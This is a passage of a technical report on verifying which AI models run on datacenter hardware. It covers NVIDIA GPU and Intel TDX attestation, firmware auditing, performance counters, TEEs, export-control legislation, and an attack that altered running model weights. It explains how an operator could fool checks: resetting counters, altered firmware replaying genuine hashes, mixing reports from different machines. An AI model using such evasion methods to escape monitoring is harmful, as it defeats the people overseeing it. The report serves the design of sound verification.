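The name of the "driver" reference file is misleading. Its records cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU and lets the operating system control the GPU. A developer investigating NVIDIA's confidential computing loaded a modified kernel driver and found that the check still passed. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explained why.

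According to the same reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads. The checking software uses these measurements and the rest of the report to produce a verdict. The verdict includes the GPU's model and unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on, and the result of each check on the nonce, signatures, certificates and reference files. NVIDIA also says attestation verifies that the hardware is operating in a secure, isolated environment. But version 3 of the verdict has no separate field for confidential mode, so the evidence for it is presumably in the measured configuration.

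None of the fields NVIDIA lists for the standard verdict identifies a process, a container, a program running on the GPU, or a set of weights. In August 2026, a developer asked on NVIDIA's forum whether the report could show which process, container or model was running at a given time (*Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*). Nobody had replied by August 20.

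Two servers with the same GPUs, firmware and configuration would produce GPU reports with the same measurements, even if one ran model M and the other ran a cheaper model. The reports' identifiers, nonces and signatures would differ, but both servers would pass. Any evidence about the model has to come from the CPU's side.

### The CPU's report

Intel (2026) says that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE. It needs a confidential virtual machine to prepare the work, exchange keys with the GPU and manage the flow of data. Red Hat (2026) similarly describes NVIDIA's confidential computing as extending the CPU's TEE to the GPU. The CPU produces a separate report on the confidential virtual machine, with its own measurements and signature.

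Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents of its attestation report. One 48-byte value, MRTD, measures the virtual machine's initial contents. Another covers the TDX module, the Intel software that manages these virtual machines. The report also includes security version numbers and a set of attributes. A verifier has to read the attributes too, because one of them turns on a debugging mode in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory, even if the initial contents are exactly right.

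Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, hold measurements made after launch. Like Caliptra's cumulative measurement, each combines its old value with every new hash, so software can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value. The registers record only the hashes that software sends them. If the virtual machine's boot loader or operating system starts a program without hashing it, the program leaves no trace there. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about the TPM, which records only the values that other components send it.

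AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Its report also includes a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory, but has no counterpart to TDX's four registers for later measurements. Virtual machines on AMD processors often record those in a software TPM, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

The CPU's report can reveal a modified driver that the GPU's report misses. All the keys that protect traffic between the kernel driver and the GPU come from a secret the two negotiate, so an altered driver could leak those keys while the GPU's own report showed nothing wrong. The developer in the forum thread concluded that the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver, possibly with Linux features that check files against known hashes. The launch measurement is enough only if it includes the driver or software that will check the driver before loading it.

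The reference values for the virtual machine also come from a different source, because chip vendors cannot publish an expected MRTD for every possible virtual machine. Whoever builds the machine image has to supply the value or publish enough for others to calculate it. This is easy for the cloud customer, who built the image. A verifier checking an operator's own service would have to get the image, or its source code, from the operator.

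### Tying the two reports together

Valid reports from a CPU and a GPU do not by themselves show that the two are working together. An operator could combine a report from a well-configured virtual machine in one server with a report from a well-configured GPU in another, while the virtual machine used a different GPU that nobody had checked.

Using the same nonce for both reports does not solve this, because two separate machines can answer the same challenge. A stronger method uses a 64-byte space in the TDX report that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data. Kostal and colleagues note that it can hold a nonce, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. If the software puts a hash of the GPU's report there, the CPU's signature covers that GPU report. The link between the chips still depends on the software, so the verifier uses the launch measurement to check that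 the software is a version that collects the report from the GPU it actually uses.

Intel offers a joint check of the CPU and GPU through its Intel Trust Authority service. In the sequence Yeluri and colleagues described, a client program inside the virtual machine gets a signed nonce from the service, uses it to request the GPU's report, and sends the service the evidence from both chips. The service checks the CPU evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's checking service. It then verifies the signature on NVIDIA's verdict and includes that verdict in its own. By June 2026, Intel had validated this for the H100 and the Blackwell-generation B200, with up to eight GPUs in one request.

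Intel's signature on the joint verdict therefore does not mean that Intel examined the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA says its own service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements, but in Intel's arrangement NVIDIA receives only the GPU evidence. Anyone who relies on a joint verdict should find out which company checked each part.

### A proposed format for the joint verdict

The document by Kostal and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA proposes a common format for such verdicts, so that a relying party can read results from different checking services in the same way. It covers TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard. The May 2026 version expired on November 22, because IETF drafts are valid for at most six months.

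A verdict in this format has an overall status and separate parts for the TDX platform, the virtual machine's operating system and each GPU. An optional field, "ear_all_submods_bound", records whether the parts are provably tied to each other, and can be true, false or unknown. The draft defines this field but does not specify a method of proof. Under the draft, a relying party is expected to release secrets only if every component is both trusted and tied to the others. The verdict also includes a temporary public key that the relying party can use to encrypt those secrets for delivery to the virtual machine.

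The draft's sample verdict shows why a relying party should read more than the overall status. The overall status and those of the TDX platform and GPU are all "affirming", the favorable result. Yet the details list the platform's security version as "OutOfDate" and cite two Intel security advisories. The sample also lists the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware among items for which the checking service found no reference value. A real service might apply stricter rules than this illustration, but the format evidently allows a favorable overall status even when some relying parties would find the details unacceptable.

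The draft also assumes that the set of CPUs and GPUs stays the same after setup and that the provider blocks anyone from adding a GPU while the machine is running. The verdict describes the machine as it was when the software collected the evidence, and any later change requires a full new check. In the sample, the verdict is valid for eight hours, so a relying party could accept it hours after the evidence was collected.

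The draft's trust model also assumes that GPUs do not share the secrets they receive with other GPUs over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Large models often need several GPUs that exchange data constantly. NVIDIA says that its HGX B200 and B300 systems can do this in confidential mode, with encrypted links among up to eight GPUs. The trust model does not cover that arrangement, which a verifier would probably encounter when checking a large model.

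### When the vendor marks its own work

NVIDIA runs the services that issue verdicts on its GPUs, supply reference values and list revoked certificates. According to NVIDIA, its build process generates the reference values along with the driver and VBIOS. This makes accidental mismatches less likely, but if someone tampered with the source code before the build, the reference values would match the altered firmware.

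The online checking service is the most convenient option, but it requires the most trust. A verifier who uses it receives a signed statement from NVIDIA that the GPU passed. If NVIDIA issued a false statement, by mistake or because a government compelled it, the verifier would have nothing else to examine unless someone had kept the report.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes an alternative in which users run the comparison on their own machine but still get reference values and revocation answers from NVIDIA. Intel's service has a similar local option with the same dependence on the vendor. Local comparison is still an improvement for a verifier that distrusts the vendor, because NVIDIA would have to sign a false reference file and send it to the verifier to deceive it. The verifier could save the file and compare it with the copies other verifiers received for the same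 version, so a false file sent to only one target would leave evidence.

A verifier is less likely to be able to do without NVIDIA's values altogether. The developer in the forum thread also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply did not offer a way. Without such a method, a verifier can record the measurements of a GPU it trusts and compare them with those of other GPUs. A match shows that the GPUs have the same firmware, but not that the firmware is good.

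Dependence on the vendor also affects whether a check can happen. If NVIDIA's online service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a joint verdict, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. NVIDIA announced that from August 15, 2025 users would need an account and an access key for all of its attestation services. In its June 2026 instructions, Intel still describes the key as optional but warns that NVIDIA does not guarantee the service without one. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that stores reference values and revocation data on the premises for sites with no internet connection. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

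These arrangements suit a business but are awkward for an international agreement. If a state's relations with the United States broke down, it might lose access to the services, and other states could then no longer run a standard check on its GPUs. Stored data would help for a time, but a local copy of the revocation list cannot include certificates revoked since the last update. The parties would also need to agree on how to treat a missing verdict. Treating it as a violation could turn an outage into a diplomatic incident, while excusing it would let an operator avoid the check by interrupting the connection.

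### What a match means

A match means that the measured components are the ones NVIDIA published for that version. NVIDIA claims more on its attestation services web page, describing attestation as independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified and "operating as intended". The comparison supports the first two claims, but only for the measured components. It cannot confirm that the firmware works as intended, since firmware published with a programming error would still match. "Independent" also seems too strong, because NVIDIA made the chip, wrote the firmware and published the reference values.

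The comparison also covers only the values that the vendor publishes. For its network cards, NVIDIA includes only measurements that affect the device's security. For the measurements that some of its systems keep in a TPM, NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* says that the company publishes only values that stay the same across machines and configurations. Nobody could publish one expected value for something that differs on every machine, but an unusual setting in an excluded component would not produce a mismatch.

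Old versions are a more practical problem. The checking software looks up the reference files for the versions the GPU reports, not the newest ones, so an operator can install a two-year-old driver whose GPU firmware has a known flaw, and the GPU will still pass.

NVIDIA can withdraw a version by revoking the certificate behind its reference file, and the certificates eventually expire. In Intel's sample verdict, the certificate for the driver's reference file expires in December 2027, while the one for the GPU's report lasts until the end of 9999. A verifier can reject old versions sooner, because the verdict includes the driver and VBIOS versions. It can set its own minimum for each and raise it whenever NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw. It should do the same for the CPU, since the draft's sample verdict shows that an out-of-date platform can still pass. Someone must then follow security announcements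 and decide how long operators may take to update. A data center cannot update every machine on the day a fix appears, so a short deadline will fail some honest operators, while a long one leaves time to exploit a publicly known flaw.

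## Firmware access: what can be learned by reading, auditing or replacing firmware

Firmware can be current, correctly signed and on the vendor's list and still contain a serious undiscovered flaw. A matching hash therefore cannot establish the argument's third premise, that known-good firmware is sound. Someone has to study the firmware, and what they can learn depends on their access.

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
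|---|---|---|
| Version numbers and hashes | Is this a version the vendor published? | Whether that version is sound |
| The chip's performance counters | How much work did the chip do, and of what general kind? | Which model did the work, and whether someone reset the counters |
| A copy of the binary (the compiled program) | Can a skilled analyst find flaws in it? | Any flaws the analyst missed |
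| Source code with a build that others can reproduce | What does the code do, and is it the code in this firmware? | Subtle flaws, and the hardware and boot code underneath |
| The right to install the verifier's own firmware | Is the chip running code that the verifier wrote? | Flaws in the hardware, and whether the operator can trust the verifier |

### Finding flaws in a compiled program

Vendors usually distribute firmware as a binary. It lacks the programmers' comments and most of the names they used, so an analyst has to work out what each part does from its machine instructions. This is slow, but it can uncover serious problems.

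NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined a BMC firmware package common in data center servers, without its source code, and found 18 vulnerabilities. They then wrote nine working exploits to see how much damage the flaws could do.

One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. Undocumented functions gave logged-in users access to the BMC's memory and password database. From the BMC, the researchers got into the server's main operating system without its password and could turn off the server's secure boot. The firmware lacked several standard defenses that make such flaws harder to exploit. Its vendor, American Megatrends, fixed the problems and coordinated updates with its customers, and NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices.

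An unmodified copy of this firmware would have matched its published hash throughout. How much that matters depends on the verifier's other evidence. Confidential computing assumes that an attacker may control the BMC and the host's boot firmware, so these flaws don't automatically expose a confidential virtual machine. A verifier who relies on ordinary secure boot, or on readings from the BMC, doesn't have that protection.

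Finding a flaw also does not remove it from servers already in use. The NVIDIA team confirmed that the firmware still had a password weakness first cataloged in 2013. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet in 2026. Of these, 24,650 gave out material derived from a password before login. One displayed a ransom note, evidently left by an intruder. A verifier who finds altered BMC firmware therefore cannot assume that the operator altered it.

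Finding eighteen flaws in a binary is enough to show that the firmware was unsound, but finding none doesn't show that firmware is sound, because the team may not have looked in the right place.

### Probing an H100 from outside

Gu and colleagues tested one of the H100's defenses without reading the chip's firmware. A GPU has control registers, small storage locations that configure the GPU and report its condition. The host can reach them through a 16 MB range of addresses. NVIDIA says confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks the host from most of these registers.

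To test this, the researchers acted as a malicious host and read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in each mode. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads (roughly 333,000 locations) returned a nonzero value, and 80.25 percent returned an error. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned a nonzero value.

This is good evidence that the firewall exists and covers most of the range, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient. NVIDIA says some registers must stay open so that the host can manage the GPU, but it has not published what each one does, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain the 1,042 exceptions. A zero can also mean either a protected register or an address with no register behind it. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which of them a host could change.

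Gu and colleagues also identified six routes by which data travels between the CPU and GPU. They could not assess the security of the one used by CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, again because the relevant code is closed.

### Source code and reproducible builds

Source code lets a reviewer follow the program's logic directly, but the chip runs a binary, which may not correspond to that source. A reviewer can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible for harmless reasons, such as the compiler inserting the date.

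With a reproducible build, a verifier could calculate the firmware's hash without relying on the vendor's word. If the vendor also documented how the chip turns the firmware file into a measurement, the verifier could produce its own reference values and depend much less on NVIDIA's list.

The firmware for the GPU System Processor in NVIDIA's GPUs usually comes packaged with the driver, so anyone can get the binary by downloading the driver. NVIDIA has not published the source code, which currently limits how fully a verifier can audit the firmware.

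Even full source code would leave some doubt. A reviewer can miss a subtle flaw, and matching builds do not rule out tampering with the build tools, because two people who use the same compromised compiler will get the same compromised file.

### When altered firmware reports on itself

Suppose a controller runs a single firmware program, and the verifier can learn about it only by sending requests that this program answers. Suppose also that the operator has secretly replaced the program with an altered one.

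A controller running altered firmware can pass a hash check by storing the genuine firmware's hash, which takes up only a few dozen bytes, and returning it on request. The verifier can rule out a stored answer by sending a nonce and requesting a hash of the nonce and the firmware together. But if the operator has kept a complete copy of the genuine firmware on the controller, the altered firmware can hash that copy with the nonce and still return the correct answer. A signature does not help either if the altered firmware can use the signing key.

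If the controller has enough storage and time, altered firmware can compute any answer the genuine firmware would give, so the verifier cannot detect the alteration by asking a cleverer question. A version number reported by the component's own firmware can be faked in the same way.

Measured boot avoids the problem because an earlier boot stage hashes the firmware that is about to run. The altered firmware therefore cannot interfere with the hashing, and a spare copy of the genuine firmware does not help the operator. On a chip like the H100, the altered firmware also does not receive the genuine version's key.

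This answer still depends on the fixed boot code, and it fails if an attacker takes over approved firmware after it starts. The attacker's code may then control what gets signed, so the verifier is again relying on a self-report, even though the signature is valid. The second premise therefore depends partly on the third, because a match is weaker evidence if the matching firmware is easy to take over.

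Components have this problem from the start if no separate root of trust measures them. An inspector on site may be able to read such a component's storage chip with independent equipment. This avoids relying on the running firmware, but it shows only what the chip contained on that day.

### Performance counters as evidence

Firmware can also help a verifier observe the workload. According to Ansari, the research organization RAND reports that H100 GPUs already have counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic with other GPUs and the CPU. RAND considers adapting these counters for governance by adding logic that would enforce maximum values set by a license.

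Such counters could expose the substitution of a model of a very different size if the verifier knows how many tokens (words or parts of words) the server processed. A model that uses all its weights for every token needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. One with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, while one with 8 billion needs about 16 billion.

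Memory traffic could help detect quantized copies of a model, which are hard to detect from the model's answers. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 leaves the number of operations about the same but shrinks the weights from 140 GB to 70 GB, so the chip reads less from memory on each pass through the model.

To make this comparison in practice, the verifier would need details of how the software runs, because servers process many users' tokens together and many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Two models with the same structure but different weights would give nearly the same counts. An operator could also add useless work to make a small model look large. That would cancel what a dishonest company saves by running the smaller model, but a state hiding a prohibited model might be willing to pay for it.

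A more basic weakness of counters is that users can directly control and reset them, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out. This control helps users find out why a program is slow, but an operator could also run a prohibited workload, reset the counters and present a low total. Ansari adds that the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces, and considers adapting them the proposed metering method that is weakest against a determined adversary.

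*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore proposes "secure meters". These would count similar quantities, including arithmetic operations and data leaving the chip, but would resist resetting and protect the readings in transit to the verifier. The signed GPU reports described earlier cover firmware and configuration, so a meter's readings would also need to be signed, together with a nonce.

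Until such meters exist, a verifier can compare the counters with a measurement the chip does not control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests power consumption, which is difficult to falsify without physical changes. If the counters show an idle GPU while a separate meter shows it drawing full power, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. Small discrepancies would be harder to interpret, because inefficient software also uses power without doing much arithmetic.

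Ansari suggests using adapted counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are cooperative, and reserving stronger designs for cases that need higher assurance. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a stronger design such as full on-chip metering, which would then take four more years to become widespread.

### Installing the verifier's own firmware

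A verifier who could write the firmware would need to infer much less from outside. Petrie and colleagues suggest investigating whether a firmware update could let processors already in AI chips and servers enforce agreed rules, without new hardware. The earlier *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes a more ambitious arrangement in which instructions must pass through a compliance processor before the main processor can load them.

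The verifier's firmware can't get past secure boot without the vendor's cooperation. NVIDIA would have to sign it or make its chips accept the verifier's key. The operator also has reason to object, because firmware with this much access might copy the operator's weights or stop its chips.

The memo proposes requiring several parties to sign the compliance firmware, so that no single party can change it. Two rival states could each read the code, build it themselves and sign only if the results matched. This protects both states from secret changes, but it also gives each a veto, which it could use to delay an urgent security fix. If the firmware stopped working without regular renewal, a state could also disable its rival's chips by refusing to sign renewals.

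### The dispute over built-in controls

People who want verifiable chips argue that similar technology is already in use. CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, points out that the iPhone's hardware helps block unauthorized apps. Google uses a hardware-based method to check remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. But in both cases, the company doing the checking designed the system for its own products or premises. Getting a customer in a rival country to agree to such checks is harder.

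China's government raised that objection on July 31, 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a GPU for the Chinese market. In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. Fortune (2025) reported that NVIDIA denied having any backdoor that would let someone control its chips remotely.

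NVIDIA gave its full argument that August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It says that a built-in way to disable GPUs would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip introduced in 1993 that let the government recover users' keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the design, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA accepts monitoring software if it is optional and the customer controls it.

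The argument is strong against a remote off switch, because anyone who stole the means to operate it could disable many machines. It is weaker against features that only report. NVIDIA's GPUs already sign reports about their own firmware, and the company sells this as a security feature. Even if there is no off switch today, a company that signs firmware updates could add one later.

NVIDIA's denial may well be true, but Chinese officials cannot confirm it with attestation, because published firmware that contained a backdoor would still match the published hash. They could learn more from source code with a reproducible build, though not about the hardware. Nothing in Gu and colleagues' scan suggests that the 1,042 open registers are a backdoor, but outsiders lack the documentation needed to rule it out.

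Such suspicion can make verification harder. By August 12, Beijing had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). If a state stops using American chips, verifiers can't use the security features in those chips to learn about its AI work.

### The Chip Security Act

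This dispute centers on the Chip Security Act, a US proposal introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, it would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users.

Tracking exported chips need not involve their firmware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would accept periodic inspections or certain certifications by American companies. A chip could also exchange signals with a trusted server, using secure software or firmware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says this method protects privacy and would let the United States approve more exports without losing track of the chips. None of these options would show what a chip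 is computing.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

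The Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill record in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one.

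In December 2025, NVIDIA described its new monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, as an opt-in service that customers install. On November 30, 2026, the company said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the software so that US officials can audit which chips they have and where. NVIDIA had previously distinguished acceptable software from a built-in control partly by whether it was optional, but the monitoring will no longer be optional for these providers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

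Fleet Intelligence also collects some of the evidence that a workload verifier would want. NVIDIA says the software gathers readings on power, utilization and network links, and checks firmware integrity daily or on demand. The program that collects this data is open source and cannot change the host's settings, but it runs on the operator's own machine, so a dishonest operator might alter it or feed it false readings. The firmware check is harder to fake because the GPU signs its measurements, but the software offers this check only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, not for the H100.

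The Act would let officials locate a smuggled chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and make the processor verify that license before connecting. A chip that needs outside permission to work would be much closer to the remote off switch that NVIDIA rejects and Chinese regulators suspect.

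## Trusted execution environments on accelerators: keeping the checked state intact while the workload runs

The argument's fourth premise is that the checked state lasts while the workload runs. This needs separate support because attestation usually happens once, at start-up. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the main technology for this, because they keep other software and devices out of the workload's memory.

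### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

The CPU encrypts the confidential virtual machine's memory with a temporary key and keeps out the host's operating system, its administrators and other devices. On the GPU, a firewall blocks the host from most of the chip's memory, an area Gu and colleagues call the Compute Protected Region.

Isolation and attestation are separate functions, and a machine can have one without the other. An ordinary server with measured boot can attest to the software it started, but an administrator could alter that software in memory an hour later without changing the recorded measurements. A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out of its memory even if nobody requests an attestation report, but without a report, a remote verifier has no evidence of the isolation. The fourth premise needs both functions.

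A TEE also protects a virtual machine only from the host, not from people whom the software inside lets in. An operator that serves its own model controls both the host and the virtual machine, so it could log in to the virtual machine as an administrator and replace a program without breaking any hardware protection. A verifier therefore needs the measured software to block such changes, for example by having no remote login and no way to start unmeasured programs. The launch measurement can show that the virtual machine is locked down this way, provided someone has examined the image that was hashed.

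The GPU has some protection against being switched out of confidential mode during a run. According to Gu and colleagues, the change takes effect only when the GPU resets. The NVIDIA patents they studied describe a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the protected memory before the host can see it. An operator who turned the mode off would lose the loaded model and have to start again.

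The CPU's isolation has a longer record of failures. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four on Intel's TDX. Breaking the CPU's isolation also undermines the GPU's protection, because the confidential virtual machine has the privileges to configure the GPU. The fixes come as firmware and microcode updates, which is another reason to set minimum versions for the CPU's firmware and microcode.

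### One batch of data through an H100

The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, so data has to travel through memory that the host can see. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, a batch of customers' questions takes this route:

1. The batch starts in the confidential virtual machine's private memory.
2. Software there encrypts it with a session key and puts the encrypted copy in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host and the GPU can both reach.
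3. One of the GPU's copy engines, the parts that move data, fetches the encrypted copy over the PCIe link between CPU and GPU. The design treats this link as untrusted.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered the data, then decrypts it into the protected region.
5. The GPU's processing cores run the model on the decrypted data. While they use the protected region, the hardware stops them from reaching memory outside it.
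6. A copy engine encrypts the answers with a different key and puts them in a staging buffer. The confidential virtual machine collects and decrypts them.

Gu and colleagues counted 44 session keys, 32 of them for the copy engines, with separate keys for each direction. Each channel advances a counter with every message, so a recorded message fails the integrity check if someone resends it.

The model's weights are transferred the same way once, when the model loads, and then stay in the protected region. Sources disagree about whether they are encrypted there. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but Gu and colleagues say it must be unencrypted for the GPU to process it. The benchmark paper assumes the security guarantees hold and does not test them, so a cautious verifier should treat the GPU's memory as isolated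 rather than encrypted. Its protection then depends on the firewall and on how hard it is to probe memory inside the chip package.

### What the host can still see and change

Gu and colleagues examined the six routes between the CPU and the GPU by modifying the open-source drivers to record traffic. For the first route, they also read the shared memory from the host's side.

| Route | Protected | Exposed |
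|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The content of commands and replies | Queue positions and other metadata |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | The data | Timing that hints at the size of large transfers |
| Reports of memory faults | The content of the reports | A pointer that moves when a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory (one address space for CPU and GPU) | The data and most command queues | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
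| Wiping of freed memory | The commands, against alteration | The text of the commands, and the signals that wiping is complete |
| CUDA programs | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of the exposed details would let a spying host learn something about what the GPU is doing but not change the model. Two might affect how the GPU works. A host could alter the queue positions in the first route to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, although it could not write new ones. It might also fake a completion signal in the fifth, so that the driver treats memory as clean before the GPU has wiped it. Gu and colleagues present these as partial weaknesses. They did not build a working attack that changed a model's output, and they reported the findings to NVIDIA.

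The CUDA route matters most to someone checking a model, because it carries the weights, the users' data and the programs that run on the GPU. The researchers saw the closed-source CUDA software collect the right kinds of encryption keys from the driver but could not observe how it used them. Their description of how CUDA data stays protected, including part of the six steps above, is an informed guess based on what the design requires.

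### From one GPU to eight

Early software for the H100 limited confidential computing to a single GPU. Gu and colleagues' server had eight H100s, but they could assign only one to a confidential virtual machine. A later mode for this generation, Protected PCIe, allows several GPUs. It encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but, for speed, leaves the direct NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted. Anyone who could tap those connections might read or alter the data that the GPUs exchange.

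Blackwell removed this limit for servers of up to eight GPUs by encrypting those connections too. The Blackwell benchmark ran models on all eight GPUs of one server in this mode, including a model with 397 billion weights. A verifier can therefore ask for TEE protection on many large deployed models, if the operator has recent hardware.

### What the protection costs

An operator is more likely to accept confidential mode if it has little effect on performance. The Blackwell benchmark measured this effect on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. Each comparison ran the same models on the same disks and GPUs, once with confidential mode on and once with it off.

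| Workload | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 | 34 to 39% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | 1 | Median 1.2% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 8 | About 3% less output |
| MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 8 | 14.4% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | Each step takes 13% longer |
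| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | Each step takes 24% longer |

The GPU does arithmetic at almost the same speed with confidential mode on or off. The extra time comes from communication, because encrypting the command channel adds about 12 microseconds whenever the CPU submits work to the GPU. One program serving a 9-billion-parameter model made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The benchmark measured an increase of 2.28 milliseconds over the 4.51 milliseconds a step took without confidential mode, or about 50 percent.

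Software can avoid much of this slowdown by recording a long series of operations and submitting them together. In a synthetic test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the CPU submitted the operations one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them as a group. The large loss for Qwen3-8B had a related cause. In confidential mode, the GPU waited after every step while the CPU read back the new tokens. A change to the serving software removed this wait.

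Encrypting the links between GPUs reduced link bandwidth by roughly 10 to 18 percent, an overhead that software cannot remove. Training slows more than serving because the GPUs have to exchange large amounts of data at every step.

NVIDIA says that confidential mode delivers up to 98 percent of normal performance, which is close to the best case in its own tests. In those tests, which ran a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on an HGX B300 system, confidential mode reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 percent across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The average loss was 3.9 percent, and only two combinations lost 2 percent or less. These figures broadly agree with the benchmark's results for well-configured serving, and a loss of a few percent is probably small enough for an auditor to ask a company to accept.

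Neither test shows how much confidential mode would slow a training run on thousands of chips, because such a run spans many servers and each test used only one. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but according to the benchmark, confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPUs of both the sending and receiving servers. The encrypted path between CPU and GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes per second in the benchmark, so a large run could slow down by much more than 13 percent. If the overhead stayed at 13 percent, an operator with 10,000 GPUs would need about 1,300 more to finish in the same time.

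The TDISP standard could remove the detour by letting devices such as GPUs and network cards exchange data directly and securely with a confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained initial support for the underlying link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow. The benchmark team still lacked the hardware and driver support to test TDISP.

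The number of checks also grows with the size of the cluster. Ten thousand GPUs in servers of eight would produce 10,000 GPU reports and 1,250 CPU reports in each round of checks. Hardware fails during long runs, so the verifier would have to check each replacement server before it joined the cluster.

### Accelerators from other makers

Researchers had proposed TEEs for GPUs before NVIDIA sold one. Graviton (2018) changed the GPU's command processor, but it could be tested only in emulation because NVIDIA's hardware was closed. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU, and did not protect against physical attacks on that connection or on the GPU's memory. Other groups tried to avoid hardware changes. Honeycomb, for example, analyzes GPU programs when they load to confirm that they are safe.

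Researchers have also designed TEEs for other AI processors, including IPUs and NPUs, where they had more freedom to change the hardware, but these designs do not show that chips on sale have TEEs. A verifier assessing an unfamiliar accelerator should ask its maker which memory the chip isolates, whether it encrypts links to other chips, and whether its signed report shows that these protections are on. The attack on Mali GPUs showed that isolating memory is not enough.

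### Changing a model's weights in memory

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Eclypsium remotely altered a running model's weights in the memory of an NVIDIA computing platform with memory protections off, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. One altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

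The attacker generally needs network access to either the BMC or a data-processing card (DPU), both of which sit beside the main processors. Certain security settings also have to be disabled. The attacker can then use the device to read and change the server's memory. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov separately describes getting past secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and using the card to attack its host's memory.

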